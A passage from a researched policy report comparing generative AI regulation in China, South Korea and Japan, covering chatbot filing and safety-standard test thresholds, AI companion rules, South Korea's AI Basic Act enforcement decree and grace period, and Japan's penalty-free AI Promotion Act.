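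Filing therefore comes before a chatbot's launch and works much like a permit. Baidu's Ernie Bot and several competitors opened to the public at the end of August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them in 2024, and provincial offices had registered another 105.

Companies that skip these steps risk having their services taken offline. In 2025 the Shanghai office of the CAC found generative AI websites that had not carried out the required security assessment or had no safeguards against prohibited content. One of the sites had cloned a user's voice without consent. The office ordered the sites offline. When three companies resumed service without approval, officials summoned them and opened formal investigations. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) calls this the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese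 regulator penalising domestic AI companies under the generative AI and deep synthesis measures.

### Turning "safe content" into pass rates

The generative AI measures require lawful, safe output but set no limit on how much output can be unsafe. That limit is in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

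The company compiles its own test questions, draws a random sample and measures the results:

| What the company tests | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% on each check |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
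| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data checked by hand | None | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
| Training data checked by software | None | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |

A model that refuses every question about politics would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and revolutionary martyrs. In a sample of 300 such questions, it may refuse no more than 15.

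The 90 per cent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it is harder to reach than it sounds because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the company must test the model's raw output, before any filtering. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and monitor what users type.

The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870 or more. This is the main weakness of the test, since a company that writes easy questions gets a better score. Monthly updates to the bank and the officials' own trials of the model reduce the problem but don't remove it.

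Some checks on training data are much stricter than the pass rates suggest. The company must sample 4,000 items and look for personal information, and it fails that check if even one item contains any without the person's consent or another legal basis. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, doubts whether regulators can enforce the text's stricter requirements, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

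### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The standard's number begins with GB/T, and the T marks it as recommended. The refusal thresholds have even less formal force, because they appear only in an appendix "for reference".

The compulsion to follow the standard comes from the filing procedure. The generative AI measures require a security assessment but do not define what counts as passing. The standard's introduction states that it supports filing and registration, and officials may use it as a reference when they evaluate a service. A company that submits results in the standard's format gives reviewers the figures they expect, while one that devises its own tests has to persuade an official who can withhold approval. Although the standard is only recommended, it has greater practical force than the guidelines of Singapore's central bank because the product cannot launch without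 approval.

Companies had learned this before the standard was final, when TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published a technical document with similar tests in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that TC260 addressed it to providers carrying out safety assessments. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compares an earlier draft with the binding measures clause by clause and describes the draft as their supporting document.

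Companies that must meet the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national cybersecurity emergency centre. The companies' involvement makes the tests practicable, but it also lets large companies shape a requirement that smaller competitors must meet.

### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

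The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and its amendment of 28 October 2025 was the first to mention AI. Legislators added the AI clause at the second of two readings, which began four days before the vote.

Article 20 commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. Every sentence is about what the state does, so the article imposes no duties on companies, sets no penalties and defines no categories of AI. It also does not expressly delegate authority to the CAC or any other ministry.

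Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* still describes Article 20 as a statutory basis for later AI rules. Drafters of a new measure can now cite a statute that mentions AI supervision, which helps them meet the requirement that ministry rules implement a higher-ranking legal text. But the basis is thin, because South Korean courts look for a purpose, content and scope in a delegation, and Article 20 gives at most the purpose.

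The higher fines in the same amendment probably matter more to companies. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan where the consequences are grave, such as a large-scale data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. The generative AI measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, so AI providers can face larger fines even though those measures did not change. The amendment also widened liability for conduct abroad.

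### Why the general AI law stalled

In 2023 and 2024 the State Council's annual plans listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the legislature. The 2025 plan replaced that entry with a promise to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, denied in Legal Daily that the change made AI legislation less urgent. Geopolitechs reports that Zhang presented the change as a way to coordinate a general law with narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular sectors, and pointed out that other bills had dropped out of such plans and later passed.

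The legislature has moved no faster. Its Standing Committee promised in March 2026 to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to CGTN (2026). The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026), as revised in April, lists 15 bills for continued deliberation and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. AI appears only among the preparatory projects. Most of those have the title of a law, but AI is listed only as a subject on which departments should research and draft legislation, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. At the session that ended on 6 November, the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others, but no AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that it also ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

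The State Council was more eager, promising in May 2026 to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). "Comprehensive legislation" could mean one statute or several coordinated ones.

Officials and commentators have given several reasons for waiting. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times (2026) that countries everywhere were struggling to balance regulating AI with supporting it. Competition with the United States probably adds to the caution, since a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act would impose costs on companies that the government wants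 to see grow. A law is also less urgent because existing measures already cover the authorities' main worry, which is what chatbots tell the public.

In 2025 several members of the legislature, including Quan Heng, a deputy from Shanghai, proposed a national law that would sort AI into risk classes and assign liability. They argued that each existing statute covers only one element of AI, such as data, and that local regulations rank too low to deal with systems that operate across provinces.

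AI provisions are also entering statutes on other subjects. The CAC's July 2026 draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law would require network services to monitor AI content and would regulate their recommendation algorithms, according to Conventus Law (2026). If the legislature passes several such laws, China will have AI duties set by statute even if it has no dedicated AI law.

### AI companions: from draft to final text

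The measures on human-like interactive AI, which cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives, show how regulators revise a rule before it becomes binding. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, citing the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law as its basis, and took comments until 25 January 2026. It issued the final text with four other bodies on 10 April, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

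*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, compared the draft and final measures. The draft applied to human-like AI in general. The final measures apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and expressly exclude educational tutors and workplace assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, which would have been very hard for a service with millions of users. Providers must now take "necessary" steps to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

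The rules for children became stricter after the draft. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other intimate relationships. They need parental consent for users under 14 and must offer separate modes for different age groups, whereas the draft required only one mode.

Other duties protect all users. The provider must send a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break, and use a pop-up or similar notice to warn those who show signs of dependence. It may not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. According to the University of Cologne, a provider must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users.

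Several large platforms responded by withdrawing what Chinese platforms call "agents", which include customised chat characters and do not necessarily act with tools. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would shut theirs down on 15 July, the day the measures took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao also announced a suspension. Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them. Some users protested at losing a long-standing companion.

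Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, who thought the companies wanted both to reduce compliance risks and to spend less on a product with limited commercial prospects. If compliance was the main reason, the closures point to a content gap. Many customised characters help with work or study, which the measures exclude, but closing the whole feature is simpler than deciding case by case which characters offer continuous emotional interaction.

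### AI agents and pilot zones

China's 2026 rules for agents that act with tools consist mostly of standards, guidance and industry pacts. Early in the year, Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. TC260 then published a 90-page report that identifies 11 security threats to agents and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. In June the government announced the country's first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each agent a "digital ID card" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).

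Industry bodies added two voluntary pacts. In July the China Internet Association released one on how agents handle personal data, with Baidu among the companies involved. In November a research academy under the industry ministry launched another with 19 partners, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the November pact's eight commitments, which range from verifying agents to protecting users.

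None of this has the force of the generative AI standard, because no filing procedure depends on it yet. A public agent built on a language model still needs the ordinary generative AI filing, but that process tests what the model writes and hardly examines what the agent does with a bank account or a company's files.

A separate set of measures applies earlier, at the research stage. In spring 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review. These require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A service centre may carry out either review, but not both for the same project.

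Since 2019 the science ministry has designated 18 pilot zones for AI development, which give local governments room to experiment and mainly support research and new uses. Shenzhen and Shanghai went further in 2022 with their own AI regulations. Shenzhen allows trials of low-risk AI products for which no national or local standard exists, as long as they meet advanced international standards. Shanghai tells its departments to list minor violations that they will not punish. Beijing planned an AI industry regulation for 2026. These regulations resemble sandboxes, but they don't exempt public chatbots from the nationally required security assessment or filing. Local governments enforce the CAC's rules on AI content and do not experiment with them.

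### Small steps or broad discretion

Chinese officials present this way of making rules as a deliberate method. In May 2026, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, praised "small incision" law-making, meaning short rules on narrow subjects that respond quickly. The record offers some support. Regulators had draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, far less time than it took to amend the Cybersecurity Law. They also listened to comments, and the final rules on generative AI and AI companions dropped requirements that companies could not have met.

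Critics can argue that the same measures give regulators wide discretion on a weak statutory basis. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministry rules to create licences. The CAC calls its procedure a filing, yet a chatbot cannot lawfully open to the public without it. The requirement covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include nearly any popular service. The generative AI measures set no deadline for the review and list no grounds for refusal. A company that disagrees has little recourse, because Chinese courts take ministry rules into account but cannot annul them.

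A statute need not contain the detail, which weakens the argument that it would be too rigid. In April 2026 legal scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft "AI Basic Law", less than half the length of two earlier proposals by other groups of scholars. It would define prohibited and high-risk uses and leave the rest to ministry rules, so regulators could keep revising their measures as quickly as they do now. It would also give rights to people affected by AI decisions and restrict the state's own use of AI. The CAC cannot impose such restrictions on courts, police and other ministries through its own rules.

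## South Korea, December 2024 to January 2026: writing the enforcement decree

South Korea worked in the opposite order to China, passing a general AI statute first and then writing the rules needed to apply it. The National Assembly passed the statute, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk-yeol. Legislators had merged 19 bills to produce it, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and had a year to write the rules before the Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

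Most of the Act is about promoting the industry. The article titles, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) publishes in English, include training data, data centres, start-ups and AI clusters, and the chapter on developing the industry has 17 articles. Companies' main duties are in only six articles, 31 to 36. Article 36 requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea.

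### What the Act leaves to later rules

The other five articles state duties in a few lines and leave the details to a presidential decree, a ministry notice or guidelines. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts all three.

| Article | What the statute requires of companies | What it leaves to later rules |
|---|---|---|
| 31, transparency | Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, label generated output, and clearly disclose output that could pass for real | Decree: methods and exceptions |
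| 32, safety of large models | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, run a risk management system, and report the results to the minister | Decree: how much computation brings a model within the article. Notice: how to comply and report |
| 33, confirmation | Review in advance whether a system is high-impact, and ask the minister to confirm if necessary | Decree: the procedure. Guidelines: criteria and examples |
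| 34, high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, put people in charge, and keep documents | Decree: how to do so, and which measures under other laws count. Notice: specific measures that the minister may recommend |
| 35, impact assessment | Make an effort to assess effects on basic rights | Decree: what an assessment contains |

In January 2025, a company could tell from the Act that recruitment software might be high-impact, because the statute lists the fields. Article 32 was less clear. It based its coverage on computation but gave no figure, so a developer could not tell whether it applied to every large language model on the market or to none.

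Article 34 also lets the minister publish specific measures in a notice, but only as recommendations, so the notice works like a guideline.

### A year of drafting

The ministry announced on 15 January 2025 that it was starting on the decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree*. The US International Trade Administration, in an early guide to the Act for American companies, expected the rules in the first half of the year, but they took until September. The June presidential election, which brought Lee Jae-myung to office, may explain part of the delay.

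Companies began lobbying long before the decree was drafted. At a parliamentary hearing in February, industry representatives complained about the rules on high-impact AI, watermarks and the ministry's power to investigate. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports a call at the hearing for a grace period of two to three years. Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, was among the speakers.

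On 8 September the ministry presented a draft to the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports 34 provisions and more than 70 rounds of consultation. On 17 September the ministry released drafts of the notices and guidelines. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry hoped to complete the formal comment procedure in October, but it opened the procedure only on 12 November, for 40 days. By then the package consisted of the decree, two notices and five guidelines. The ministry took comments on the notices and guidelines until 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

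American industry groups wrote some of the most detailed comments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected to the transparency duties, the process for deciding what counts as high-impact AI and the impact assessment requirements. CCIA (2025) also asked for more precise definitions. The Business Software Alliance commented in October and again on 22 December, when it raised concerns about obligations the ministry had added to the November version.

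The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, blamed the Act itself for much of the trouble. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), it asked the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an "AI system" to systems that create new governance problems. The Act's definition covers software that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying autonomy, which includes much ordinary business software. The ministry could not have made this change, because a decree cannot rewrite a definition in its parent Act.

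On 24 December, two days after comments closed, the ministry named the five issues that had drawn the most comment. According to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025), they included the definition of AI businesses and the duties of each type, transparency, the safety of large models, and the procedure for confirming whether AI is high-impact. MLex reported that the ministry nevertheless decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted and promised to manage it flexibly. Two days was a short time to consider 40 days of comments, but officials had been hearing most of these arguments since September.

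The National Assembly amended the Act before it came into force. The changes, passed on 31 December, included a definition of training data and stronger protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments. They took effect in July 2026. In January, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for debating further amendments as soon as the law applied.

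The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day together with the Act, so the Act was never in force without it. South Korea's statute on promulgating laws requires at least 30 days between the promulgation and the start of a rule that imposes duties, unless there is a special reason for urgency. Companies that had followed the drafts were reasonably well prepared because the final text changed little, but small companies that had waited for the official version had one day to prepare.

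### Did the signed decree contain any duties?

*President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in the online technology rules tracker Digital Policy Alert, reports that Presidential Decree No. 36053 leaves out all the drafted provisions on transparency, safety, accountability and enforcement. According to the entry, the decree only sets its own starting date, repeals the old rules on the AI strategy committee and makes transitional arrangements for the committee's staff. The entry marks the draft as "rejected".

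According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, Article 23 of the signed decree covers transparency, Article 24 large models, Article 25 the identification of high-impact AI, Articles 27 and 28 the duties and assessments that follow, and Article 29 foreign companies' representatives. Each number is one higher than in the November draft, so officials probably inserted an article near the beginning and kept the rest in order. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also cites Decree No. 36053 for the rules on notices, labels and confirmation requests, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* tells American exporters to comply with the decree's requirements.

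The mistake probably arose because whoever wrote the tracker's entry summarised the decree's "supplementary provisions" as if they were the whole decree. The entry's citations show that everything it describes comes from those provisions. In South Korean legislation, they follow the main text, have their own numbering and cover starting dates, repeals and transitions. A second Digital Policy Alert entry on the same decree mentions an appendix on digital medical devices, which would have no purpose in a decree about starting dates and committee staff.

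Unlike the ministry's guidelines, the decree is legally binding. Andrew Eichen, an American lawyer, describes both as interpretive and not legally binding in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the decree as "hard law".

### Who counts as an AI business

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", meaning companies, organisations, individuals and public bodies that do business related to AI. These include developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and what Shin & Kim calls deployers, which offer products or services that use a developer's AI. A company can be both, for example if it builds its own generative model and sells a loan-screening service based on it.

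The decree could not change these definitions, so the ministry adjusted the obligations that follow from them. The November draft treats a company as having carried out the measures for high-impact AI if the developer of the system it builds on has done so, or if the company has taken equivalent measures under another statute. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* gives the Digital Medical Products Act as an example. A maker of diagnostic software that has already satisfied the medical regulator should not need a second set of documents for the science ministry.

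These provisions reduce duplication but leave a larger problem with the definition. The Act places no duties on "users", the people and organisations that receive an AI product or service. An employer that buys recruitment software and applies it to its own job applicants appears to be a user. If so, the software company must have a plan for explaining results and protecting users, while the employer that rejects the applicant has no duty under these articles. Applicants have a right under Article 3 to ask for a clear explanation of an AI result that affects them, as far as technically and reasonably possible, but the Act's list of duties that the minister can enforce by order doesn't include that right.

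### Notices and labels

The decree specifies how companies must give users the information required by the statute's transparency rules. A company can give the advance notice in its contract, manual or terms of service, or on the screen. For ordinary output, such as a generated article or cartoon, it may use a visible label or one that only software can read, such as a watermark. The November draft also required a company that chose a machine-readable label to tell people in a readable form that the output was AI-made.

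Output that people could mistake for reality needs a disclosure they can clearly recognise. A hidden watermark is not enough, and the company must take account of its users' age and physical condition. A service for older people might need larger lettering or a spoken warning. The statute itself relaxes this duty for artistic and creative works, so that the label does not get in the way of enjoying them.

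The decree also exempts companies from some or all of the notices and labels where the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name, or where they use AI only for internal business. In the November draft, the ministry reserved the power to add further exceptions by notice. This lets it adapt to new products within weeks, but also lets officials narrow a statutory duty without going back to the cabinet.

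### The 10^26 threshold

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least the amount of computation set by the decree, which is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold counts all the calculations used in training, so it does not depend on the speed of the computers. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing a million billion calculations a second, would need about four months to reach it.

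The ministry chose 10^26, the figure in California's law on frontier models, over the 10^25 that the European Union uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk.

It then went further. The November draft set the figure and provided for extra criteria reflecting technical progress and the level of risk. According to Shin & Kim, the signed decree covers a model only if it meets three conditions:

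- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
- it applies the most advanced AI technology;
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on basic rights.

The two extra conditions matter because they require judgement, while the first can be measured. A developer can add up its computation, although the decree leaves hard questions about what to count to the ministry's notice and guidelines. A developer whose model passes 10^26 can still argue that competitors have overtaken it, or that its effects on basic rights are modest. The confirmation procedure in Article 33 covers only high-impact AI, so developers cannot use it to settle that argument in advance.

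This is a content gap, because the Act lets the decree set only the level of computation and the decree adds two further tests. A court challenge is unlikely, since the companies that could sue benefit from the narrower rule. The National Assembly could object, but the government would not have to change the decree. There is also a practical case for the extra tests. A fixed number becomes outdated as more companies can afford large training runs, and without the tests the article would gradually cover models that nobody considers dangerous.

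A company covered by Article 32 must report the results of its risk management to the minister. Its AI system can also be high-impact if somebody uses it in a listed field, in which case both sets of duties apply, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains.

### The test for high-impact AI

The Act defines an AI system as high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and a company or public body uses it in one of the listed fields. The ten fields in CSET's translation are energy, drinking water, health care services, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions on individuals' rights such as hiring and loans, transport, government decisions on public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The ministry listed no additional fields among the key provisions of its November draft.

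The list makes the second step fairly easy. Companies disagree about the first, because the statute doesn't say how significant an effect must be. Under the draft decree, a company should consider the field of use, the effect of the risk on basic rights, the likely severity and frequency of the harm, and the particular features of the sector. For example, a company might sell two hiring tools. One scores applicants and hides those below a cut-off from the recruiter. The other corrects spelling in job advertisements. Both are used in recruitment, but only the first can end an applicant's chance of a job, and it does so thousands of times a year.

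The company makes this assessment itself before it offers the product. If it is unsure, it may send the ministry a request with a description of the service and other supporting documents. The ministry ordinarily has 30 days to reply. It can extend this once, by another 30 days, but must tell the company in writing why and for how long. Unlike China's filing for chatbots, the procedure is optional. A South Korean company may launch without asking anyone, but it risks the ministry later disagreeing with its assessment.

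A company that provides high-impact AI must then run a risk management plan, prepare a way of explaining the system's results, protect users, assign people to supervise the system, and document all this. The decree adds that the company must keep the documents for five years and post the main points, including the name and contact details of the people in charge, at its premises or on its website. The company may leave out trade secrets.

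The November draft lists seven items for an impact assessment, and the ministry illustrated several of them with recruitment. The assessment would identify the people affected (job seekers), the right at stake (equality) and the possible harm (discrimination by gender). It would describe how the customer uses the tool, such as recruiters consulting the score for reference. It would also set out how the company measures the effects, how it prevents harm and compensates people, and what it will improve. The Act only asks companies to make an effort to do an assessment. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

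### The grace period

Under Article 40 of the Act, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the duties on labels, large models or high-impact AI. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, explains that the ministry could order a provider of high-impact AI to stop offering it until the required measures are in place. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000). The ministry can impose a fine of up to the same amount without a prior order when a company fails to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, or when a foreign company fails to appoint a required representative.

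The ministry has suspended nearly all of this for at least a year from 22 January 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed a grace period only for fines. By January the grace period also covered fact-finding investigations and, according to Shin & Kim, corrective orders. This was a large extension, because most breaches of the Act can lead to a fine only after an investigation and an order.

The science ministry will still investigate in very exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations. It also processes requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and companies can put questions to a help desk at the Korea Software Industry Association. The ministry's promises about its own Act do not affect other regulators, so the Personal Information Protection Commission can still fine a company that unlawfully trains a model on personal data.

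The duties have applied since the first day. A company that ignores them until the grace period ends is in breach throughout, and has no right to have that breach disregarded afterwards. The grace period has no fixed end date, but it must last "at least one year", so the earliest it can end is 22 January 2027. An open-ended period is somewhat less certain than the two to three years that industry had asked for, and possibly just as long.

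The grace period is a ministry announcement, not a provision of the Act, so the ministry can extend or end it without asking the National Assembly. South Korean administrative law protects people who reasonably rely on official statements, so a company fined for a minor lapse in 2026 would have a good argument against the fine. That argument would not help a company whose product had killed somebody, because the ministry announced that exception at the start.

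### The regulatory sandbox

While the grace period relaxes enforcement of the AI Basic Act, South Korea's older regulatory sandbox relaxes other laws. The government opened the sandbox in January 2019 for digital technology and industrial products, and added schemes for finance and for designated regions that April. Each scheme has its own statute and ministry.

In the digital and industrial schemes, a company can ask for three kinds of help. The first is rapid confirmation of which rules apply to a new product. If the responsible agencies don't reply within 30 days, the company may assume that it needs no permit. The second is a temporary permit to sell a product for which existing law has no suitable standard. The third is a demonstration exemption, which allows the company to test something that the law forbids, within limits on place, time and number of users. Permits and exemptions ordinarily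 last up to two years, and the government can extend them. The company must usually carry liability insurance.

Delivery robots show how a trial can lead to new law. In late 2019 the robot maker Robotis obtained an exemption to test robots outdoors, when traffic law still treated them as vehicles and so kept them off pavements. Amendments that took effect in autumn 2023 opened pavements to robots with a safety certificate. The sandbox has also allowed developers of self-driving systems to train them on unblurred street video, although data protection law would otherwise require the developers to make the people in it unrecognisable.

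Article 19 of the AI Basic Act requires the ministry to support the use of existing permits and exemptions for products that incorporate AI. The Act does not create its own sandbox, and it contains little from which a company would need an exemption, because it bans no type of AI and requires no licence. AI companies mostly meet obstacles in data, medical, financial and traffic law. The government addressed some of these in an "AI Regulatory Rationalization Roadmap" on 27 November 2025, while the comment period on the decree was still open. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* describes the roadmap as the first such plan for an emerging industry.

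### An emptied law or minimum regulation

Soon after the September draft appeared, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min criticized it sharply in an article entitled *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Many observers abroad had expected something like the European Union's AI Act, but Min argued that the ministry had made the regulatory part of the law largely symbolic by limiting its scope and postponing its consequences.

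The ministry hardly disputes this description. In September it presented the draft as "minimum necessary regulation", in the words of Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, and in November it said it had put promotion ahead of regulation. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, called the decree a cornerstone for making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The ministry believes that a domestic industry still catching up with American and Chinese competitors needs clear, light duties and time to learn them.

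However, the National Assembly wrote much of what Min criticises into the law itself, and no decree could have changed it. Legislators capped fines at 30 million won, a trivial sum for a company large enough to train a frontier model. They required companies only to make an effort to carry out impact assessments, exempted users and banned no uses of AI. The ministry even made the law somewhat more demanding on high-impact AI by requiring companies to publish their safeguards and keep records for five years.

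Min's charge fits the treatment of large models much better. The Assembly asked the government for a number, and the government added two conditions that any developer can dispute. The suspension of investigations was also the ministry's own decision. Without investigations, it will rarely learn whether companies label their output or have a risk plan, so it will end the grace period knowing less than it might have about which rules work. It could have suspended only the fines and kept the power to investigate, as it first proposed.

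The ministry can tighten the threshold, the exceptions and the documentation rules later by amending the decree. It first amended the decree within six months, in a revision that the government approved in July 2026, after the Assembly's December amendments. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the revision dealt with public procurement, help for vulnerable groups to use AI, and support for start-ups.

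## Japan since May 2025: a law without penalties, filled in by guidelines

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no fines, whereas South Korea created fines but suspended most of them for a year or more. The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. The first two chapters took effect when it was promulgated on 4 June, and the chapters on the Basic Plan and the strategy headquarters followed on 1 September. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, notes that only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, is in substance addressed to companies.

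### What the Act requires

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or who uses AI in a business. This includes an employer that screens job applicants with AI, which the South Korean Act appears to leave out. In the translation by Japanese Law Translation, these businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act, whereas citizens need only endeavor to do so. The Act does not specify what businesses must do to cooperate, and it sets no penalty for refusing.

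Most of the other articles are instructions to the government:

| Article | Instruction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Write guidelines in line with international norms | Guideline of 19 December 2025 |
| 16 | Collect information on AI, analyse cases in which its misuse harmed people's rights, and give guidance, advice and information on that basis | Surveys on sexual deepfakes and on AI in hiring |
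| 18 | Adopt a Basic Plan by cabinet decision | Plans of 23 December 2025 and 14 July 2026 |
| 19 to 24 | Set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, with all other ministers as members | First meeting on 12 September 2025 |

The headquarters can ask ministries and public bodies for documents and explanations. Where it finds this "particularly necessary", it can also ask anyone else, including companies, but it cannot compel them to answer. Its strength comes from its members, the ministers who control the privacy, copyright, telecoms and product safety laws that do carry penalties.

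### Why the detail comes without penalties

The Act grew out of a study group that the Cabinet Office formed in July 2024. Minoru Kiuchi, then science and technology minister, said at a meeting in June 2025 that the bill built on the group's interim report of February 2025 (Cabinet Office, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* summarises the report's guiding principle as promoting innovation while mitigating risks. Officials had already decided against penalties by January 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* described a planned power to investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not handle, which suggests that the drafters expected those laws to handle most cases.

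The government also worried more about too little AI than too much. In the first Basic Plan, it conceded that people in Japan did not yet use AI actively in daily life and work, and that the country invested less in AI than even some smaller economies. According to White & Case, the draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside 502.7 billion yen for the plan's four policies, including 455.9 billion for strengthening AI development and 1.1 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the total, for governance.

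The Act delegates matters to cabinet order only for the running of the headquarters, so the cabinet cannot turn the cooperation duty into specific obligations. That leaves the government with a plan and guidelines, both of which it can revise without asking the Diet. The Diet can still add duties later. Article 10 requires the government to take the legislative measures needed to carry out its AI policy, and a supplementary provision requires it to review how the Act is working.

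### The guideline of December 2025

The headquarters adopted its guideline under Article 13 more than six months after that article took effect. The delay was harmless because nobody could be punished in the meantime. The public consultation lasted only a week, from 5 to 11 December. It drew 377 comments, 308 of them from individuals, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. Some respondents wanted technology for identifying AI-made content to be compulsory. Others argued that tracing the owners of huge amounts of training data would hold back innovation and that businesses should decide for themselves. Eight days after the consultation closed, the headquarters adopted a text that asks companies to add watermarks and similar tools "as necessary".

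The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) lists ten elements to consider, including safety, fairness, transparency and fair competition, rather than giving a single definition of appropriate AI. It leaves each organisation to apply them according to its size, its role and the risks of its system. It then addresses particular groups.

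Companies that develop or provide AI have five tasks, and so do research institutes that supply their AI to others:

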